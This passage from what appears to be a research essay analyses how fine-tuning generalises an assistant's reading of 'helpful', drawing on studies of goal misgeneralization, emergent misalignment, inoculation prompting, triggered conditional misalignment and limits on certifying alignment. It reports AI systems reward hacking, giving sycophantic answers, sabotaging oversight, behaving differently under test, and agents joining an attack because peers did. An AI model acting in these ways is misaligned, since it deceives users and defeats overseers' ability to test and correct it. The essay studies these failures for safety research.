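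"Go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" all fit the training levels perfectly. A test with a permeable end wall separated the last two, and the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. A second component of the agent, which estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one system, trained together on the same levels, had therefore learned different proxies.

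Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and more randomisation helped further. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained agents on 100,000 levels, of which 2% would be 2,000. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere, including places where it had never encountered one.

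Other proxies were harder to remove. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a region near the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Few people would have predicted from the training mazes, or from any obvious notion of simplicity, that the agent would favour colour over shape.

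A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay treats the 2% result as evidence against counting arguments, because astronomically many strange policies fit the mixed levels, yet training produced an agent that looks for coins. That is a fair point about strange policies, but Steven Byrnes's reply in the same discussion is about schemers, which would also pass the randomised levels. He thinks the CoinRun agents are far from capable of scheming, so their behaviour is no evidence about it either way.

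A short answer with a good grade plays the same role for an assistant as a moved coin does in CoinRun. The CoinRun results suggest that a small share of such answers could be enough to weaken L, but the blurred-feature experiment suggests that even 5% might be too few. The results may differ because a coin is easy to see, so the intended rule in CoinRun was hardly more complex than the proxy.

For A, the equivalent of a moved coin is a better-informed rater's label on a case that the usual rater gets wrong. How much weight A gets also depends on the kind of mistakes the usual rater makes. If the mistakes are arbitrary, a rule that reproduces them needs a list of exceptions, so the preference for simple rules makes the network less likely to learn it. If raters tend to approve of answers that sound confident, one simple feature predicts many of their mistakes, and the same preference makes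 the network more likely to learn them.

### Smooth functions and sudden switches

Belrose and Pope argue that the preference for low-frequency functions also counts against scheming. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could now succeed, and a function that changes slowly can't do that. If they are right, S should get little weight. They don't test this claim, but the neuron allows a small test of it.

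Suppose we train the neuron until *b* reaches 3. If the input goes from 0 to 1 at the date, S gets 0.1% of the weight. If it goes from 0 to 0.1, the neuron follows S only if *w* started below −30, which practically never happens. If it goes from 0 to 10, a *w* below −0.3 is enough, and S gets 38%. So the more the cue changes the input, the less smoothness protects H.

The cue that nobody can stop the system might be only a few words in a long text, but a small cue isn't necessarily safe. A useful assistant has to respond differently to "take both medicines" and "don't take both medicines", so its early layers must turn some small differences in the text into large differences in the numbers that later layers receive. The later layers can then switch behaviour without computing a steep function. Whether a network amplifies this particular cue depends on whether doing so helped in training,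 and it might well have helped if the system has to keep track of who is supervising it.

Smoothness can also favour a departure from H. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent appeared to pursue coins. When the coin moves, its rule, "go right", stays the same, but the intended behaviour changes. An assistant that follows A doesn't need a switch either, because it can keep giving convincing answers in the same way to users who, unlike its raters, can't tell that the answers are wrong.

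## What a pretrained language model takes an evaluative word to mean

Engineers first *pretrain* an assistant's network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, which includes many reviews, references and complaints that use the word "helpful". They then *fine-tune* the network by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as graded answers. The tendencies the network acquired in pretraining are its *learned prior*, and they influence which reading of "helpful" it follows when the labels are consistent with several.

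Nobody can write down a pretrained model's prior over readings of a word like "helpful", but researchers can probe it by fine-tuning the model on examples that fit several readings and then asking it questions whose answers depend on the reading.

### Fine-tuning as an update

Human text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model predicts it better if it picks up which kind produced the passage at hand. We can idealise a pretrained model as a mixture of characters:

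$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c\,P_c(y \mid x)$$

Here *w*_c is the weight of character *c*, and P_c(*y* | *x*) is the probability that this character would answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Exact updating multiplies each character's weight by the probability that character gave to the answer, as in Tenenbaum's model of the number game. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account of this kind, called *persona selection*, in which fine-tuning moves the assistant towards the characters that best match the examples.

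Suppose a malicious programmer starts with a millionth of the weight of a conscientious one, but is ten times as likely to write code with a hidden security flaw. After six examples of such code, the two have equal weight, and after twelve, the malicious programmer has a million times the weight of the conscientious one. If the same character also answers questions about medicine and dinner parties, the flawed code will change those answers too. If every reading has equal weight, the labels on some cases give no information about the others, so such a change would be evidence against equal weights.

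### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered requests for Python code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the training set had 6,000 examples, and 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, against 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

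Betley and colleagues used two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The second is more informative because it changed the user's request but not the assistant's answers. The model seems to have generalised from what the code implied about someone who would supply it unasked.

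An assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise helpful would write the insecure code in the examples with the same probability as a generally malicious one. Exact Bayesian updating on those examples therefore leaves the odds between the two characters unchanged. If the malicious character misbehaved on every test question and the otherwise helpful one on none, a 20% rate of misbehaviour would mean prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the otherwise helpful character.

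We shouldn't take that figure literally. The 48 questions would give odds of about 16 to 1. When Betley and colleagues changed the prompts to evoke a coding context, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%, which would put the malicious character ahead. But even these rough figures are inconsistent with the simpler measures. Counting readings gives no reason for code to affect advice about medicines. Counting English words gives "malicious" about ten billion times the weight of "malicious when coding", because the second phrase has two more words, so nearly every answer should have been misaligned.

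Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer produced misalignment across 44 unrelated test questions, but the correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

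Training on harmless examples can also produce misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. It apparently connects bad taste with bad conduct, a link few people would have included in a definition of either.

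Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. From this they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler parts, many of which people can interpret. One part, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them.

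*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning simply weakens earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar rates of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

If "bad" is easy to specify, "good" might be too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through insecure code, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment on their test. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such fast recoveries. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues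 matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Part of the apparent recovery therefore depended on the length of the answers, as L would.

### The general solution and the narrow one

A network could learn to sabotage code and behave well everywhere else, or it could learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that these narrow and general solutions correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning learns the general one by default. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. The narrow solution therefore exists, as the poisoned image classifiers did, but ordinary training tends not to find it.

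Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using five different step-size schedules, to test whether any of them would make the model behave better on other topics without raising the training loss. No run clearly did. They tested only one model and one dataset, so the result shows only that an obvious change to the training procedure wasn't enough in this case.

The preference for the general solution both helps and harms H. "Helpful" is a general word too, and a model that generalizes from bad advice about cars to bad advice about everything should also tend to generalize from good advice. A patchwork reading that matches H on medicines but not on tax would be at the same disadvantage as narrow misalignment. But A is just as general as H, so this preference doesn't favor either one over the other.

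Nadaf tested whether the general structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answer to read twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. He found the directions along which activity differed for each of four unrelated topics, then measured the overlap between topics on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

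He then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had received no bad advice produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that the concept was already in the model for fine-tuning to use. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate the two solutions. Nadaf's models also failed to reproduce Betley's contrast in their written answers. Training on insecure code led to misalignment in 1.8–5.2% of answers, and training on the same code for teaching led to it in 4.5–8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in how the first training step changed the probabilities of prepared answers.

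Nadaf contrasts this *inference* account, in which training examples are evidence about their author, with an *accumulation* account, in which broad effects are a by-product of changes that serve the narrow task. One version of the inference account predicts that the loss is unusually flat along the directions he found, so that moving along them would barely change the loss. He found that their total curvature was about seven times that of random directions, so flatness doesn't explain why fine-tuning moves the model this way.

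The comparison with updating fails in other ways. Exact updating depends only on the prior and the examples, but Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally rises as training pushes the loss lower on the same data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also makes a model's characters cruder and harder to tell apart, whereas reweighting a fixed list of characters would leave each one unchanged. The pretrained model also only partly predicts the result. Across test questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the harmlessness of its answers and that of the fine-tuned models' answers, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other.

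The form of the examples also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the human-written documents that most activate misaligned personas. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. This fits the inference account, since an answer in the assistant's own role is much stronger evidence of how the assistant behaves than a document by a stranger.

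### The same answers for a different reason

In the mixture, each example multiplies the odds of a malicious character against a conscientious one by

$$\frac{P_{\text{malicious}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{conscientious}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt *x*. If the prompt gives a conscientious assistant a good reason to write insecure code, the ratio falls towards 1 and the example stops being evidence of malice. That would explain why training on the same code did so little harm when the user wanted it for a class.

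Tan and colleagues turned this into a training method, *inoculation prompting*. During training, they include an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait in the prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

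When a model was trained on insecure code, an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction describing a habit of making subtle errors in code also greatly reduced broad misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right instruction makes the examples less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure in training to change its behaviour everywhere.

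They also showed that the effect depends on what a model has already learned. They trained a smaller model to answer in capitals when its instructions named it Alice. After this training, the name alone worked as an inoculation against answering in capitals, though it hadn't before.

An explanation has to be quite good to keep the odds of malice from rising. If each insecure example still favours malice by a factor of only 1.001, 6,000 examples multiply those odds by about 400. This holds for the idealised mixture, and real training may not follow it closely.

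What a model already takes to be true also affects how fine-tuning changes it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. They measured the model's "belief" in an answer by the probability it gave that answer in a multiple-choice question. The less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst.

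They also trained the model on false versions of twelve facts, using two kinds of dataset for each. The first was generated under instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The second described a world in which the false version was true and drew out the consequences. On 11 of the 12 facts, the second dataset caused less misalignment. After training on the first, the model was most misaligned when its internal activity still favoured the true version. Safety filters flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, though they caught at least 76% of openly harmful advice.

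This makes mistakes in human grades more important. Suppose a rater approves of the reassurance about two dangerous medicines, and the pretrained model assigns a high probability to their being dangerous. Under program length, the grade is one exception that takes about 23 bits to list. Under the learned prior, it may also be evidence for a speaker who says things he doesn't believe, a trait that extends far beyond medicines. The more accurate the model's pharmacology, the stronger this evidence would be. In the experiments, though, every answer in a dataset contained the falsehood, whereas most graded answers are presumably sound. This difference matters because Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the proportion of wrong answers.

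### Readings that change with a cue

Mixing in good examples hides the problem from standard tests but may not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, then asked the usual test questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad data. They call misbehaviour that appears only with such a cue *conditional misalignment*.

| Training | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
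|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% (question about boredom on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer requested as a Python string) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% (same cue) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as class material) |

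The fish recipes fit a reading much like S: follow H unless fish comes up, in which case do harm. Suppose this reading takes 50 more bits to specify than "always do harm". If each safe recipe is twice as likely under the conditional reading as under "always do harm", fifty safe recipes offset those bits. A few thousand good examples can therefore give a conditional reading a large advantage over a plainly bad one, while leaving it well ahead of H, which can't account for the poison.

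These results make S more plausible in one respect. The models responded to the cue with general misconduct that the training data had never shown, such as harmful answers about making money in the maritime industry. So a late-switching reading doesn't need a detailed rule for what comes after the switch, because the model already has a notion of "bad" that can fill the place. But the results don't show that a switch will form without help. All these datasets contained bad examples, and the cues resembled them. In S as Arvan describes it, the condition never comes up in training, and all the examples before it are good.

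A realistic version comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025, as summarised by Dubiński and colleagues) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model carried out tasks by itself with software tools. The change from chatting to carrying out tasks was enough to bring out the misalignment, though nobody had planted a trigger.

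Inoculation can create new cues. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten runs when they tested without the instruction, but rose to nearly 100% when they included it. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite.

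*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar problem with an invented word that marked a quarantined setting. Putting that word in a test prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and negating the instruction often didn't help. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during the inoculated training, and that similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning does.

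Some changes to the training narrow the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation only for examples with the unwanted trait and pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered the figure to 3.1%, from 18.4% in a similar experiment without it. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may explain the behaviour as the teaching purpose did.

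### Bits needed to adapt a model

The 15.6 bits for "helpful" were only an illustration, but researchers have now measured something close to conditional description length on real models. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : \text{score of } p \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

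where *p* is a program and δ is the score it has to reach. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. Its length counts all of these, though not the model or the standard software libraries.

The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the score of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. To reach their best scores on following checkable instructions, the models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. After further training by the models' developers, much shorter programs were enough, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. This may be partly because the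 developers had trained the models on examples of the same tasks.

Pretraining accounts for most of what the short programs achieve. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from a version of Olmo3-7B with random parameters, the best program they found solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pretrained version. If answering helpfully is like these tasks, a program of a few kilobytes could be enough to get fairly helpful answers from a pretrained model.

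But "helpful" may not be like them. A program can check a sum or count the words in an answer, but it can't check whether the answer served the user as the trainers intended. Measuring the complexity of helpfulness this way would require human raters or another model to score it, and that would measure A. The figures are also upper limits, since there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. The gap between H and A may be only a few dozen bits, which is too small for upper limits in the thousands to reveal.

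### Approval in place of help

An assistant that followed A would tell people what they like to hear and would exploit gaps in whatever checks its work. Researchers have found both habits in language models and call them *sycophancy* and *reward hacking*. An example of reward hacking is writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) attributes both habits to training signals that imperfectly represent what developers want.

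One of their experiments shows how sycophancy can arise even when every training answer is right. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on problems that ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each example, the user proposed a correct solution, and the assistant praised it, confirmed it and worked through the problem. Every example therefore fitted both "confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user proposes", and the trained model also confirmed wrong solutions. So pretraining on human text did not favor the first rule, which was the intended one, strongly enough for the model to follow it instead of the second.

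It's less clear that the model learned anything about approval. "Always agree" is also an easy rule that requires no arithmetic, so a preference for simple features would have led to the same behaviour. Sycophancy is evidence that the model doesn't follow H exactly, but it could come from A, from a shortcut like L, or from a mostly sound grasp of helpfulness with one flaw. A general reading like A would also predict that the model exploits weaknesses in its raters unrelated to flattery.

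The evidence from reward hacking comes closer to this. In MacDiarmid's work, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. Wang and colleagues found a milder result when they trained on reward hacking in real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. In both cases, training rewarded the cheating, so A fit the training better, and its success doesn't prove that it had the larger prior weight.

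Inoculation can remove that advantage. If a user asks for code that works on the given test and fails on everything else, code that does this is helpful under H too, so the example fits H as well as A without a better-informed rater having to correct the label. Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on solutions that hard-coded the answers to visible tests. When the training prompts requested such code, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

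The method is sensitive to wording. On the divisor problems, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. It would be hard to predict from ordinary English that these two words differ in what they imply about helpfulness.

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to optimism against Barnett, that a system can predict what people call helpful without being moved by it, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. One reply is that a novelist has aims of her own before she starts writing, whereas a pretrained network need not have any that compete with the character it plays. If the character's answers control what the system does, a good enough imitation of help is helpful. This reply is reasonable where people have written plenty about what a helpful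 assistant would do. But human writing includes both helpful characters and characters who want the rater's approval, and the reply depends on fine-tuning having selected a helpful one.

Experiments support the distinction behind the objection. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their model on wrong answers, and it then gave wrong answers to new questions in the same fields. In multiple-choice tests on those questions, it still gave the true answers a higher probability. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had misaligned them and less harmful after retraining. The misaligned models could still apply the word "harmful" to their own conduct roughly as people would, even though they kept giving harmful answers.

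## What a high or low weight would show

Suppose researchers agreed on a measure and calculated that a certain method of training assistants puts 99% of the weight on the aligned set. Whether this is reassuring depends on where they set the cutoff for counting a reading as aligned, how many systems people train, and how hard those systems search for answers that score well under their reading of "helpful".

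### How wide the aligned set is

Yudkowsky uses a future without boredom to illustrate the view that a small error in values loses most of what matters. If he is right, the aligned set contains little besides H. The opposite view is that near misses are acceptable, because an assistant that misjudges a few odd requests is still useful. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and calls perfect alignment a mistaken goal, since human values are too vague and differ too much between people to define one exact target. In that case H is a cluster of readings, and limiting the aligned set to one of them would be arbitrary.

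The same measure can be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether readings close to H count as aligned. Suppose it gives H one millionth of the weight and gives 95% to readings that differ from H in fewer than one case in a thousand. The aligned set then has at least 95% of the weight if those readings count, but only a millionth if H alone does. To be reassured, someone who thinks values are fragile needs a measure that concentrates its weight on H itself, while someone who accepts near misses only needs most of the weight to be close to H.

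Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses a family of systems simple enough to work this out exactly. Each system takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than its parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. The right output is always 1, so the system is wrong on a share θ of the inputs. Agarwal counts it as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the aligned weight is 5%, the same as the tolerance. If training always produces a θ between 0 and 0.05, with every value equally likely, the aligned weight is 100%. With the same training, the weight falls to 20% if we tolerate errors on only 1% of inputs, and to zero if we tolerate none.

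Drawing the boundary sensibly also requires weighting each error by the harm it could do, because a mistake on a question about rare surnames matters much less than a mistake about whether to let people switch the assistant off.

Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment is good enough. He agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but thinks that rare failures add up at scale, that one failure can spread if systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems whose departures from alignment help them persist or perform. The first worry is the least troubling. If an assistant gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is bad, it gives a thousand bad answers a day. That does real harm, but people can notice the bad answers and reduce their number. Copying and competition are more serious because they can make a rare error common.

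### How optimisation narrows it

A small difference between two readings also matters more when a system searches extensively for the answer that scores highest under its reading. Suppose the rater's-approval reading A differs from H on one in 10,000 possible answers, and each of these is a convincing falsehood that scores higher under A than every honest answer. An assistant using *best-of-n sampling* writes several candidate answers and sends the user the one that scores highest under A.

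| Candidates | Chance that the user gets a falsehood |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The assistant follows the same reading in every row, but A goes from a near miss with one candidate to a disaster with 100,000. The assumption that falsehoods always score highest is harsh, but Großmann cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found failures of this general type in best-of-n sampling, and Skalse and colleagues (2022), who showed formally that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

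The direction of the error also matters. Suppose a reading wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000 but never accepts a bad one. With 100,000 good candidates, the assistant loses about ten and picks from the rest, so the user hardly notices. A reading that is slightly too strict can therefore remain a near miss under heavy optimisation, while one that is slightly too lenient may not. A makes both kinds of error, and a search for high scores finds the bad answers it accepts.

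A system that searches millions of plans therefore has a smaller aligned set than one that writes a single answer, and it needs a measure more concentrated around H.

### One risk per trained system

Let *e* be the weight that the measure gives to bad readings, and suppose *e* = 0.001. Every copy of a trained network has the same parameters and therefore the same reading, so the risk applies to the network as a whole, not to each answer separately. If the network gives a million answers, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them comes from a bad reading and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The average is a thousand, as it would be if each answer carried a separate 0.1% risk, but giving more answers doesn't bring the actual share from a bad reading closer to 0.1%.

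Training more systems does add to it. If *N* systems each have an independent risk *e*, the probability that at least one has a bad reading is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

For *e* = 0.001 and *N* = 100, this probability is about 9.5%. For a thousand systems, it is 63%. Keeping it below 1% for a hundred systems requires *e* to be at most about 0.0001. A weight of 0.001 would refute the claim that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, but it could still be too high if a single bad system could do irreversible harm.

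The formula assumes that the systems' readings are independent, which is unlikely if companies adapt the same pretrained models. Suppose a hundred assistants come from five pretrained models, twenty from each, and every assistant inherits its model's reading. The chance that at least one assistant is bad is then only about 0.5%, but one bad model would produce twenty bad assistants. If all hundred come from a single model, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are bad.

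*e* can express the chance of an outcome that varies from run to run, like the 0.1% of runs in which the single neuron ended on S. It can also express our ignorance about a training method that gives the same result every time. After Wang and Murfet added one set of examples, all 100 of their bracket networks learned the same wrong rule. Someone who had given that outcome a 0.1% probability beforehand would have been wrong to multiply the risk by the number of runs, because one run would have shown nearly as much as all 100 did.

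Systems can also influence one another after training. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents recognised the attack as unintended and took part anyway. One gave its peers' participation as a reason. The agents' failures were therefore not independent, even if each agent would have behaved well alone.

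### What nobody can certify

Some results about alignment hold under any measure because they concern what people can prove about a system rather than how likely it is to be good.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies tests of a system that may pick up signs of being in a test. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers observe only finitely many interactions.
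- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on a signal that goes along with testing.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

So no such test can tell those two systems apart. They give each answer with the same probability, so every set of test results has the same probability under both, and any rule for turning results into a verdict is equally likely to give each verdict for either system. The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It is close to Goodman's puzzle, with "in a test" in place of "before now".

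Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated walker that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All the test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the later ones do. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% afterwards, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48.381% afterwards. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have found the difference, so the theorem describes the limits of a particular set of tests.

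He also proves that a system can't behave very differently in tests and in real use if it can barely tell them apart:

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

*V* is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any set of actions, and *I* is the information, in nats, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test. If *I* is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. But this limit applies to behaviour averaged over all inputs. If one real conversation in a million gives the system a chance to seize power, *I* can be tiny even if all the bad behaviour happens in that conversation.

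None of this makes the bad system likely, because test results that fit both systems equally well don't change the odds between them. Santos-Grueiro himself denies that compliance implies deception.

He does answer people who hope that such switches won't form because training tends to produce simple rules. With about 1,500 examples and ordinary fine-tuning, he taught a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. This shows that a switch is easy to teach, but not that one will form without being taught, because the training examples showed both behaviors, as did Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data.

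### Three properties a certificate can't combine

Agarwal's trilemma concerns a procedure that declares systems aligned or misaligned. The procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one over the full range of inputs, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal assumes that the systems can be highly expressive, and that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system agree on all of them.

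The threshold systems illustrate the statistical half of the proof. Suppose a verifier checks the outputs at *x* = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 both output 1 every time, but only the first is aligned. Because their outputs are identical, a sound verifier has to refuse both, including the aligned one.

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 training runs produce a θ below 0.05 and the other produces a θ of 0.06. The verifier still has to refuse every system, although each is 99.9% likely to be aligned. If we swap those proportions, each is 0.1% likely to be aligned, and the verifier still has to refuse them all. So the fact that a system can't be certified as aligned doesn't imply that it's unlikely to be aligned.

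One more question, at *x* = 0.05, would settle the matter in this example. Agarwal's general bound avoids this by placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its questions. After *n* questions, the verifier then wrongly fails to certify at least 1/(2(*n*+1)) of the range of θ. Placing the boundary afterwards is a fair model of "helpful", since nobody knows where to look for that word's boundary. A verifier could also read θ directly, but the statistical proof covers only verifiers that judge a system by its outputs.

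Verifiers that inspect a network's parameters are limited by computation. Checking such properties is NP-hard even for standard feedforward networks, so no known method is fast on all of them, and most computer scientists think none exists. The question is undecidable for systems that can simulate any computer, though Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't strictly among these because their memory and precision are limited. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier to check. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to keep its output above a threshold throughout a square region. A fast, sound method certified up to 49% of the region and gave no verdict for the larger portions tested.

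Anyone who accepts a small chance of certifying a misaligned system can do without soundness. If an assistant answers 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of requests from the same source. According to Agarwal, all current evaluation methods give this kind of statistical assurance, and the practical difficulty is that testers have no true alignment score to check their verdicts against. For A and H, the same answers may fool both the rater who set the training and the rater who sets the test.

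### What agreement costs

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, measures how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to reach agreement. In his framework, *N* agents face *M* tasks, and each task has a function that scores every possible state of the world. The agents exchange messages until their expectations of the score differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. The definition therefore allows near misses. He proves that there are tasks for which any method of communicating needs

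$$\Omega\!\left(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits, where Ω means that the cost grows at least this fast.

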